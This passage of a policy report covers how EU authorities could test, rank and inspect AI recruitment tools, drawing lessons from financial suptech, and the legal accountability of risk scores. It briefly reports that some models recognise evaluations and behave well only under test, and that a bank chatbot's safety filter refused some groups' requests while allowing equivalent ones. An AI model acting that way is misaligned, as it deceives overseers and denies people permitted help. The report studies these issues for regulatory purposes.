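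Recruitment software often behaves differently in a provider's demonstration than in an employer's hands because the settings differ. A provider might demonstrate its sorter with a cut-off of 60 points, while a supermarket chain uses 80 and a different list of required skills. A gap of four percentage points in invitation rates between groups of applicants could be considerably smaller or larger under the chain's settings. The authority should therefore test at least one real employer's configuration, and record the version, the settings and the date. It can also send the same applications through the provider's test account and the employer's account, and compare the results.

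Some recent models also show signs of recognising evaluations, so good behaviour in a test does not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

Products keep changing after the test. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a provider planned from the start to retrain its sorter every month, the retraining may not count as a substantial modification, even though the sorter could treat applicants differently after each round. If the sorter runs on another company's model, an update to that model could also change how the sorter treats applicants, without the provider changing anything.

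Even an unchanged sorter can get worse. The EDPS describes data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. For instance, if most applicants began writing their CVs with a chatbot, a sorter trained on older CVs might no longer be able to tell the new ones apart. The EDPS includes continuous validation in its description of an AI system's life cycle for reasons like this.

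An authority that carries out 20 inspections a year cannot repeat each one every month, but it can automate part of the work. It could keep 200 matched pairs for each type of job, run them every three months through the sorters it has already inspected, and investigate any large change. It could do this itself or through a shared EU testing facility. With only 200 pairs, it would detect only large changes, because a four-point gap with the same proportions as in the earlier example would have a margin of error of almost four points.

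Authorities also need to repeat tests after finding that a system does not comply. Under Article 79, the provider then has at most 15 working days to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider in a hurry may simply train the sorter to give equal scores to the pairs of applications that inspectors used. The authority should therefore keep those pairs secret where it can, and check the correction with new applications for other jobs, written in a different style.

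## Staff, suppliers and shared systems needed to run the tools

A regulator can rank 400 recruitment systems in a spreadsheet. Most of the work is collecting comparable information on each system and acting on the ranking. A small authority has to decide how much of that work to do itself, how much to buy from suppliers and how much to share with other countries.

### What has to be in place first

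An authority needs one identifier for each provider, product and version, and a list of which employers use which product, so that it can link records about the same system. For example, it might hold three records about one CV sorter: a register entry under the trade name, a complaint that names only the supermarket that used it, and an incident report from the provider that gives the sorter's EU database number. Any software will treat these as three unrelated cases until someone links them.

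Gentilini, who works at Luxembourg's financial supervisor, puts this standardisation at the start of the process that turns raw reports into risk scores, because early mistakes grow in later steps. In finance, a single wrong identifier can link a bank to the wrong trading partner and distort its apparent importance to the financial system.

The authority also needs a legal right to combine the records. As Gentilini points out, a supervisor that collects data under one law may not be free to use them for another purpose. This matters most in countries such as Ireland, where about 15 bodies share market surveillance. If the law doesn't let them exchange files on the same provider, even a well-designed common database will lack many of the records it needs.

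Gentilini lists the staff a data-driven supervisor needs as data scientists, engineers, data governance specialists, and lawyers and supervisors who know the field. Private firms often pay such people more than regulators do. The staff also have to understand one another's work. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer assessing robustness who looks for a benchmark with a threshold, while a lawyer reading the same article of the AI Act thinks about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check whether the other's work is adequate. To inspect a CV-sorting tool, they would also need someone who knows how employers recruit.

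Computing is a smaller obstacle at first, because an ordinary laptop can rank 400 systems or analyse the results of 1,000 matched applications. The authority needs secure servers once it handles millions of logged applications or uses a language model to read confidential documents.

Finally, a regulator needs staff with time to act on the results. In the earlier monitoring example, an authority with 20 inspections received about 240 false alarms a year. More software would help that authority only if it also had staff to sort the alarms.

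### What financial supervisors have learned

Financial supervisors have the most experience with supervisory technology, or suptech, the software and data analysis that a regulator uses in its own supervision. *Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses a 2024 survey that asked 112 financial authorities in 97 countries which of 104 possible uses of suptech they had tried and how far they had got.

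On average, the authorities had 6.9 tools in operation, 2.8 working prototypes and 4.7 proofs of concept, which are early trials of whether an idea can work. Many authorities had no tools, while one had 45 in operation. The analysis therefore first estimates what makes an authority likely to have any tool, and then what is associated with having more tools among authorities that have at least one.

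Having a dedicated suptech unit was the factor most clearly linked to the number of tools. Authorities with such a unit had about 6.5 more tools in operation than similar authorities without one (95% confidence interval about 2.5 to 10.5). An authority's size made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for small regulators, although the typical authority in the sample had about 340 employees and the smallest about 30.

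Gambacorta and colleagues also looked at written strategies for data management, digital transformation and suptech. Authorities with only one of these strategies had eight or nine fewer tools in operation than authorities with none. Those with all three had about 20 more according to the paper's summary, and 24 more according to its detailed results. The second figure has a confidence interval from about 8 to 40, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. A plausible explanation for the lower number of tools among authorities with one strategy is that a suptech strategy on its own encourages experiments, which then fail for lack of usable data or staff.

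These are correlations, and the unit may be a result of the tools, since an authority with 20 tools has good reason to set up a unit to look after them. The study also counts tools without measuring whether supervision improved. A program that sorts licence applications counts as much as one that predicts bank failures. The count also leaves out how often inspectors use the tools, so an authority with three tools in daily use may be better off than one with 30 that are ignored.

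Evidence about effects on companies is rarer. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief by a research partnership that promotes access to finance, cites a study by Degryse and colleagues of Brazil's central bank. The central bank's suptech revealed inconsistencies in how commercial banks reported risk. Those banks then tightened credit to less creditworthy firms, which hurt the firms' performance, although the supervisor had not required any change. A supervisor's tool can therefore harm companies other than those it is used to monitor.

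CGAP also reports that 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies use suptech, compared with 53% in emerging and developing economies. In the brief's summary these figures refer to AI-powered suptech, but in its main text they refer to suptech of any kind. The main text's version is more plausible, because only 30% of the surveyed authorities in emerging and developing economies were reported there to be piloting AI tools or using them to a limited extent.

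Money probably explains part of the gap. Inadequate budgets worried 60% of authorities in emerging and developing economies and 36% in advanced ones. About 40% of authorities in emerging and developing economies also named weak IT capacity or a lack of data analysis skills as a barrier. But among authorities with at least one tool, Gambacorta and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of tools in operation, after controlling for other characteristics, so introducing a first tool may be harder than adding more.

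### Gentilini's framework and its limits

Gentilini's 2026 framework is a design for a supervisor that scores every firm continuously from the reports that firms already file. The score adds up the following product for each problem i:

Score = Σ sᵢ × g(pᵢ) × h(mᵢ) × uᵢ × πᵢ

Here, s is the severity of the problem, p is how long it has lasted, m is the firm's importance, u is the uncertainty in the data, and π is a weight for current policy priorities. The functions g and h let the supervisor give extra weight to long-lasting problems and important firms. Uncertainty raises the score, so a firm cannot improve its position by filing poor data.

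Suppose two CV sorters have the same fault, with severity 3 and a policy weight of 1. The first has had the fault for a year (factor 2), handles many applicants (2) and has incomplete records (1.5), so it scores 18. The second developed the fault recently, handles few applicants and has good records (1 each), so it scores 3. The first should clearly rank higher, but it is not necessarily six times as urgent, for the same reason that products of ranks can mislead.

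Fixed rules then set a minimum response. Seriously deficient data lead to at least a desk review. A problem that lasts for, say, three reporting periods, or that occurs at a very important firm, leads to an inspection or a formal correction plan. A firm that fails to make an agreed correction faces enforcement.

Gentilini acknowledges that supervisors cannot remove every error from the data, that a model can go out of date, and that firms can game it. Comparing two firms' reports of the same transaction will not reveal a mistake that both made. A single threshold for very different businesses produces false alarms. The framework therefore supplements inspections and professional judgment, and Gentilini does not promise that it will lower total spending in the short run.

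### What carries over to AI regulators

The framework depends on regular, standardised reports. Under EU rules on derivatives, for example, both parties to a trade report it, so a supervisor can compare the two versions. By contrast, a provider of an AI tool that sorts CVs registers the product, updates the entry when something changes and reports serious incidents. It files no monthly or quarterly returns, and no one else reports the same figures.

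Without regular reports from providers, an AI authority cannot count how many reporting periods a fault has lasted, or assume that a provider that reports nothing has no problems. It also cannot expect the low cost per firm that financial regulators achieve by reusing existing reports. To get similar data, it would have to ask providers one by one or persuade legislators to require regular reporting, as the OBSERVE proposal would.

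The organisational lessons carry over better, because they don't depend on what the data describe. An AI authority needs common identifiers, a team with clear responsibility for the tools, and rules for responding to the results. It may also have to protect that team's time from other work. Gambacorta and colleagues found that supervisors devoted only to banking were more likely than central banks to have tools in operation, and suggest that supervision in a central bank competes with other work for resources. Many AI authorities also have other duties, because governments have given the task to existing regulators of communications, data protection or product safety.

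### Training AI supervisors

The largest European training effort so far ran from December 2023 to December 2025. UNESCO carried it out with European Commission support, mainly for the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure but also for the Dutch and European working groups of AI authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person. Eight specialised modules received more than 200 registrations. The project also produced a map of the steps to compliance with the AI Act, a training toolkit, a board game about supervision and three case studies. The case studies cover an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public bodies and the labelling of AI-generated content.

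The European Commission reports the training's results as attendance and participants' opinions. Of those who answered, 97% said the training met their needs and expectations, and 100% said the case studies helped them understand key concepts. An organiser can use these answers to decide whether to repeat a course, but they don't measure whether participants can spot a biased CV sorter.

A better way to measure the training would be to give inspectors a file with ten planted faults beforehand and a comparable file six months afterward. If they found four faults at first and seven later, and untrained colleagues did not improve, the training probably worked. It could improve supervision only if those inspectors then carried out inspections.

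The European Commission says the training also helped create a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities. Such a network could be more useful to a small authority than another course if its members exchanged test methods and inspection results.

### Building, buying or sharing

Gambacorta and colleagues found that among 70 financial authorities with at least one suptech tool in use or development, 54% combined their own work with outside suppliers, 31% built everything themselves and 14% relied on suppliers alone. Authorities that relied on suppliers alone were 62 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that built their own tools. The researchers suspect this is because supervisors distrust products whose workings they cannot see. But this result comes from only 36 authorities, and their finding that authorities using public cloud services were more likely to use AI rests on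 about five cloud users.

For a small authority, cost may settle the matter. Gentilini models the total cost over several years like this:

C = F + Σ (c_run + c_case × nₜ)

F is the cost of setting up the system, c_run is the yearly running cost, c_case is the cost of each case that staff follow up, and nₜ is the number of such cases in year t. Setting up a platform costs about as much for 400 products as for 4,000, so large markets benefit most.

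Take some invented prices. A targeting tool costs €1 million to set up and €200,000 a year to run, which comes to €400,000 a year over five years. An inspection costs €20,000, so the authority in the running example already spends €400,000 a year on its 20 inspections. It now receives another €400,000 a year. The hit rates below are the earlier ones, 17% for inspectors' own choices and 30% for the ranking:

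| Use of the €800,000 | Inspections a year | Defective systems found |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, inspectors choose | 40 | 6.8 |
| The authority's own tool | 20 | 6 |
| A tool shared equally by ten authorities | 38 | 11.4 |

On these assumptions, a small authority that builds its own tool does slightly worse than one that hires more inspectors. An authority that shares a tool does better than one that hires, because it pays only the equivalent of two inspections. The table overstates the results of the options with more inspections, since hit rates usually fall further down a list. It also leaves out the cost of getting ten authorities to agree.

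Some financial regulators already share software. CGAP reports that 21 central banks in Africa and Asia use the same banking supervision software and plan to add AI functions to it.

### Suppliers who also serve the supervised companies

Buying is the quickest way to get a tool, but the supplier may also work for the companies the authority supervises. CGAP warns that a cyberattack, outage or data breach at a shared supplier could harm the supervisor and the firms it supervises at the same time. Suppose 30 of the 400 recruitment systems run on one company's language model, and the authority uses the same model to sort incoming complaints. If a faulty update made the 30 systems reject suitable applicants, it could also cause the authority's tool to sort complaints about those systems incorrectly.

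The same problem can arise even when the service works properly. If a provider uses a language model to write its technical documentation and the authority uses the same model to check it, both may miss the same error. Gentilini warns of a similar problem with mistakes that two reporting parties share. The authority can reduce the risk by using a different model for the check or having a person read a random sample of the documents that passed.

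A firm that sells compliance software to AI providers and a risk ranking to the regulator has a conflict of interest. It knows what raises a risk score and could help its software customers look safer, even if nobody at the firm intends to cheat. It might also see complaints about a customer's competitor, or the competitor's source code.

An authority can manage some supplier risks through the contract. It can require the supplier to disclose which supervised companies it serves, keep the staff and data for that work separate from the authority's, and not train models on the authority's files. The contract should also let outside auditors examine the tool and let the authority take its data away in a standard format. Without the right to take its data, the authority may find after five years that it can't afford to change supplier. CGAP says dependence on a small set of global vendors is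 a particular risk for authorities in poorer countries, but a small European authority might have just as little bargaining power.

### Shared EU systems

EU law already provides for several shared systems. One is ICSMS, a common database for market surveillance that the Commission maintains under Article 34 of Regulation 2019/1020. After an in-depth check of a product, an authority must enter its test reports, the measures it took and any correction by the company. If Portugal has already tested a CV sorter, inspectors in Finland can look up the result before they start their own check.

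The regulation also requires authorities in other countries to presume that a product is non-compliant if one authority has decided so, unless their own investigation leads to a different conclusion. But the database was developed around physical goods. A barcode is enough to identify a kettle, but inspectors of a CV-sorting tool would also need to record its version, the underlying model and the employer's settings so that other authorities could tell whether the result applied to the product they were examining.

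Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate Union testing support structures. These structures test AI systems at the request of market surveillance authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. A shared laboratory could maintain one set of matched job applications for all 27 EU countries, though it would have to adapt the set to each language and job market.

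The AI Office is a less likely source of help with recruitment software. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of about 40. The small differences may reflect recruitment or different ways of counting.

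ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported at the end of July 2026 that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Office had trouble hiring in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article compared the Office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute had at its start. National authorities will be looking for many of the same specialists.

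National authorities can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 to advise them and the Office. The panel will focus on general-purpose models and systems, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It could therefore help an authority understand the model behind a CV sorter, but perhaps not the recruitment decisions that rely on that model.

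### Sandboxes as a source of evidence

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision. Each EU member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Authorities can use sandboxes to try out their test methods before relying on them in inspections.

Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Office, describe a pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Legal experts from an EU sandbox project acted as the national authority. The testers ran the system in English, Italian and French, and the results differed enough that testing in only one language would have been misleading. Users could initially manipulate the agent into accepting incomplete answers.

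In the pilot, the start-up had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests. If companies always pay, sandbox evidence will come mostly from those that can afford thorough tests. The team also had no data protection experts during testing, so it had to assume which answers were correct.

In a separate project outside a sandbox, the researchers tested a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for bias. They began with seven sensitive categories, such as country of origin, and the bank's customer service staff helped them expand the list to eleven. The chatbot showed no overt discrimination, but its safety filter refused some requests from certain groups while allowing equivalent requests from others. Inspectors who looked only for insulting or unequal answers could easily have missed this.

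Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their way of organising these projects improved the outcome. They also cite Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved regulation as a whole.

Sandbox results would also bias a targeting model. Companies apply to take part, and a provider with something to hide would stay away, so the systems in a sandbox are probably better than average. An authority can learn from a sandbox how to find a fault, but should not use the results to estimate how common it is on the market.

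### An order of adoption for a small authority

The evidence favours starting with what is cheap and useful on its own. For the authority in the running example, a sensible order would be:

1. **Settle the law and the identifiers.** The authority obtains the right to exchange files with other regulators and gives every provider, product and version a single number. It can do this before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.
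2. **Form a small permanent team.** An analyst, a lawyer and an inspector who knows recruitment could be enough at first. They should write one short plan for data, staff and tools together, since single strategies went with fewer working tools in finance.
3. **Rank the systems with a points table.** The team keeps a few inspections for random selection and records every result in a format that other countries can use.
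4. **Borrow tests before writing new ones.** It can try matched applications in a sandbox, ask a Union testing structure for help and check the common database for earlier results.
5. **Buy software to read documents.** By now the team has files that its own lawyers have classified, so it can measure a supplier's error rates before it signs a contract.
6. **Ask for regular figures from a few large providers.** Five products that handle most of the country's applications would give the authority much of the benefit of continuous monitoring and far fewer false alarms than all 400.
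7. **Train a targeting model with other countries.** Alone, the authority would need 15 years to collect 300 inspection results. If all 27 member states carried out 20 comparable inspections a year, they would have 540 after the first year, provided that their inspectors meant the same thing by a serious defect.

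## Accountability for decisions based on a risk score

Suppose the authority in the running example inspects a start-up's CV sorter because the product ranks seventh out of 400. The authority's duties to the start-up depend on how it uses the score. It might use the score to choose whom to inspect, to justify a demand for information, to support a finding that the provider broke the law, or to order the product's withdrawal or impose a fine. The start-up has few rights when the authority chooses it for inspection and considerably more when it faces a fine.

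### What a provider is owed at each stage

The basic rule is Article 18 of the European Union's Regulation 2019/1020. When a market surveillance authority takes a "measure, decision or order", it must state the exact grounds and tell the company how and by when it can appeal. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

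Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies the right to be heard, to see their file and to be given reasons for a decision, but it binds only EU bodies such as the AI Office. National authorities have to follow similar general principles of EU law. Article 47 guarantees access to a court in both cases.

| Use of the score | Reasons | Hearing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
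| Choosing whom to inspect | None owed to the provider under these rules | None | No separate appeal |
| Demanding information | The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose; national authorities may ask only for what is relevant and necessary | Probably none beforehand | A court can review a binding demand |
| Finding a breach | Exact grounds | At least 10 working days; the AI Office must also send preliminary findings | National courts, or the EU courts for the AI Office |
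| Ordering withdrawal or a fine | Exact grounds; a fine must also reflect factors such as gravity and negligence | As above, or afterwards if a withdrawal is urgent | As above; the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines |

The law is least clear about demands for information. A binding demand is an "order" if the regulation is read literally, so the authority would have to hear the provider first. But the same regulation allows unannounced inspections, which would be pointless if the provider had ten days' warning. A provider can at least go to court. In a Luxembourg tax case in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company ordered to hand over information must be able to challenge the order directly, without first disobeying it and risking a fine.

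Regulation 2019/1020 lets an authority use any information as evidence of a breach, including a risk score, but the score would prove very little. At the 30% precision assumed earlier, an authority that treated a high rank as proof of a serious defect would be wrong seven times out of ten. A high rank is therefore not an adequate ground for a decision. An adequate ground would be a finding that the provider can check and dispute, such as a test in which the product invited 40 fewer women than men across 1,000 matched pairs.

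To withdraw a product because it presents a serious risk, an authority also needs a risk assessment under Article 19 that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. A ranking based on complaints and company size does not meet this requirement.

These safeguards also leave applicants exposed to the fault for longer. The provider gets at least 10 working days to respond and may then get up to 15 to correct the fault, or about five weeks in all. If the sorter causes 200 applicants a year to lose an interview, about 19 more will lose one in that time. For a larger product or a more serious harm, the authority might have good reason to use the urgent procedure.

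### Proceedings before the AI Office

The AI Office has more detailed rules for the systems it supervises. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, it can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but can be fined for a misleading answer. The company must answer a decision, but can challenge it in the EU courts. The Office has already used simple requests in its separate role as supervisor of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent the first on 24 August 2026, and that the requests were less simple than the name suggests.

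If the Office needs a national judge's permission to enter a company's premises, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach but cannot demand its case file. If a risk score were the main reason for the suspicion, the Office might have to explain the score to the judge.

The company has a right to see the Office's file, but not the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. An internal ranking would probably fall within this exception, so a company could go through the whole case without seeing its score. That is defensible if the score only prompted the Office to open the case, but if the Office relied on the score to prove the breach, the company would need to see it to defend itself properly.

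The Commission published draft rules on these proceedings on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that only outside advisers would get access to the file. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. If a breach ended in January 2028 and the AI Office took one of those steps in January 2032, it could still impose a fine until January 2037.

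The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers general-purpose models, shows how access through advisers can work. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents on the file, but may not share the contents with their client.

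The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the October draft, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment over time limits. The concern about informants seems justified because, under the rules for general-purpose models, people who volunteer a document agree that the Commission may give access to it. An employer who depends on a provider's software might therefore choose not to report a fault.

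### Does selection need an explanation?

Regulators have a reasonable argument for not explaining why they chose a particular company to inspect:

1. Selection does not change the company's legal position.
2. An authority owes reasons only for acts that do change it.
3. If the authority chose the wrong company, the inspection will clear it and no real harm is done.
4. Companies that knew the reasons could use them to avoid inspection.

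Selection largely leaves a company's legal position unchanged. A provider must obey the law and submit to inspections whatever its rank.

An authority owes an explanation for its choice of whom to inspect, even if that choice has no legal effects, but not necessarily to the provider or in advance. Article 11 of Regulation 2019/1020 obliges authorities to carry out all their duties "independently, impartially and without bias", and choosing whom to inspect is one of those duties. If an authority keeps no record of its reasons, neither a court nor an auditor can check whether it favoured domestic firms.

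The idea that a mistaken inspection does no real harm depends on what the inspection costs. Suppose each one costs the provider €20,000 in staff time and legal advice. At 30% precision, 14 of the 20 providers inspected each year have no serious defect, and together they lose €280,000. (Random selection would be worse for blameless providers as a group, since 18 of them would lose €360,000.)

For a small company, an inspection can cost more than the penalty for breaking the law. The AI Act caps a small firm's fine for breaching most provider obligations at 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €400,000 would pay a fine of at most €12,000, while the inspection would cost it €20,000 even if it had done nothing wrong. Member states may let authorities reclaim their own costs from a company that breaks the rules, but the regulation does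 not provide for compensating a company that complied. The company could claim damages under EU law only if the authority had committed a sufficiently serious breach, and a lawful inspection that found nothing is not a breach.

Repeated selection is even harder to justify. If the authority drew 20 of 400 systems at random each year, the chance of a given system being selected five years in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. A provider whose system is selected that often can safely conclude that something in the ranking keeps putting it near the top.

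Suppose its first inspection found nothing, and inspectors detect 80% of serious defects. The probability that the system is seriously defective falls from 30% to:

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

This is below the market average of 10%. Unless the product has changed or new complaints have arrived, inspecting the provider again is a worse choice than inspecting one at random. An authority whose ranking ignores clean results treats that provider unfairly and wastes an inspection that might have found a defective system elsewhere.

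Companies could exploit the reasons an authority gives for an inspection, but the risk depends on how much the authority reveals and when. If the authority writes to a provider after the inspection that it acted on three independent complaints or chose the product at random, the provider could do much less with that information than with the exact weights used in the risk score.

The argument therefore supports withholding the reasons for an inspection from the provider beforehand, but it does not justify leaving them unrecorded. A sensible rule would require the regulator to record its reasons in one or two sentences when it makes the selection and give them to the provider once the case closes. A senior official would also have to approve any further inspection of an unchanged product that passed its last one.

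### Two Dutch cases

Two cases from the Netherlands test the claim that selection does no harm. Both concern people rather than companies.

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a government system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. Municipalities and other public bodies could ask the social affairs ministry to run a project, typically in a poor neighbourhood. A foundation linked the participating bodies' records, which could come from 17 categories of data, including work, debts and benefits. The foundation replaced names with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then examined the matches, discarded some and sent the participating bodies risk reports on the rest, which meant only that those people were worth investigating.

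On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but found that outsiders could not adequately check this system. The state had not disclosed the model or its indicators, and did not automatically tell people that a report about them existed. The court also could not rule out that projects in poor neighbourhoods led to discrimination.

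The state had argued, much as in the regulators' case above, that a risk report has no legal consequences of its own. The court agreed, but still found that a report significantly affected the person's private life. It did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of data protection law. The state did not appeal.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated whole groups of their clients as suspects. Officials stopped payments to many families before establishing that they had done anything wrong. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a document, often had to repay a full year's benefit, which could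 amount to tens of thousands of euros.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

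The strict repayment rule would have ruined families even if officials had selected them at random, so the model alone did not cause the harm. But the case undermines the assumption that later stages will correct a bad selection. Parents could object and appeal, but for years the courts upheld the rule. The committee criticised the administrative courts and parliament as well as the tax authority.

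### What differs when the subject is a company

A company facing an inspection has less to lose than a family investigated for benefits fraud. It has no private life of the kind the SyRI judgment protects, although European human rights law gives its premises some protection against arbitrary searches. An inspection does not cut off its income, whereas the Dutch parents lost income when their benefits stopped. The company can usually afford a lawyer, and it chose to sell a product that the law regulates. If the regulator does not inspect it, job applicants may also be left at risk, whereas a benefits office that drops a weak fraud case mainly risks public money.

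Some of what went wrong could still happen to a company. If an authority restricted every product above a certain score while it investigated, a start-up could lose its customers before anyone had tested its CV sorter. Article 18 rules this out except in urgent cases, and an authority should not treat a high score alone as urgent. Foreign providers could face a version of the nationality problem if their country of origin raised their score without evidence that their products were worse. The court's main criticism of SyRI, that nobody could check it, would also apply to a tool that scores companies.

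The difference between companies and people is also less clear in small firms. If the provider is one developer working under her own name, her company's past breaches and complaints are information about her.

### Does the law cover the regulator's own tool?

FinTech Global's *Regulators' AI tools face the accountability test*, which summarises a post by the compliance-software vendor Sherlocq, lists four questions that it describes as unanswered everywhere: who reviews a supervisor's own models, what remedy exists when a model is wrong, what happens when a model inherits bias from past enforcement, and who is liable for the harm. This understates the remedies available in the EU, where a provider can challenge any resulting finding or order, but it is more accurate about the models themselves.

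The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce an output. A points table with weights set by experts lacks this ability. A targeting model trained on inspection results probably has it, although the Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude some simple statistical methods.

Even if the targeting model is an AI system, it is probably not high-risk under the Act. The closest category in the Act's high-risk list is law enforcement, and its entries on prediction and profiling concern people. The Act also defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, while a market surveillance authority normally imposes administrative measures. A recital on the ban on predicting crime from people's profiles supports the same conclusion, because it excludes software that uses suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of financial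 fraud by companies.

The answer could change with a small change of purpose:

| Tool | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranks CV sorters or their providers | Not high-risk |
| Predicts whether a provider's director will commit a crime, for the police | High-risk, or banned if it relies only on profiling |
| Helps decide who receives or must repay a public benefit | High-risk |
| Assigns inspections to staff according to their past behaviour | High-risk, as an employment use |

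The last row is easy to overlook. If an authority builds an AI system to correct for differences in how strict its inspectors are, using the system to manage its own staff could be high-risk, even if using it to rank companies is unregulated.

An authority whose tool is not high-risk can still adopt some of the same precautions. For example, it could voluntarily assess how its ranking affects fundamental rights, paying particular attention to small providers and to groups of applicants who rarely complain. Uuk reported that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for these assessments, which certain deployers must carry out.

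Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it applies to complainants, named directors and sole traders, but not to a limited company itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so a limited company cannot rely on it.

### Scores that others rely on heavily

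The leading judgment on when a score counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these probabilities to banks as scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that only the bank made a decision.

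The Court of Justice disagreed. According to the National Law Review, the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two main parts of the reasoning. The first was the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

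A similar test is useful for a regulator, even where the GDPR does not apply. If inspectors visit all of the top 20 systems on a list, the score effectively determines who gets inspected. The inspectors still determine who broke the law, as long as they clear the 14 providers without serious defects. If they instead found breaches at 19 of the 20, the authority should ask whether the ranking had become very accurate or the inspectors had begun to confirm whatever it predicted. A second team could find out by testing some of the same products without knowing their scores.

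For a sole trader, the legal question is whether an inspection affects her as significantly as the refusal of a loan. An inspection that costs her €20,000 might well do so, but neither SCHUFA nor SyRI settles the question. In such cases, an authority would be prudent to have a person decide whether to inspect, and to be able to show that this person really considered the decision.

### When a person reviews the score

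For a decision to count as human, 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, who also considered all the relevant data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials in the Dutch childcare case received no information about why an application had a high score. They could therefore check the application for errors, but not the reasons for its score.

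Research on whether officials defer to scores has produced mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, possibly because the Dutch benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

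Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For some time, a software fault caused wrong scores to be displayed in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

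The hotline staff could hear the caller's account and see other records. An official with only a score and three minutes per file has no comparable way to notice a mistake. The evidence suggests that reviewers can catch errors if they have independent information, so it does not support the common claim that people simply obey algorithms. An authority can arrange for reviewers to have that information.

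One way to make inspectors think before accepting a risk score is to have them record their own judgment before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others with the same aim in an experiment with 199 participants. As a group, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced it most, so an authority should expect some complaints from its staff. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, not companies to inspect.

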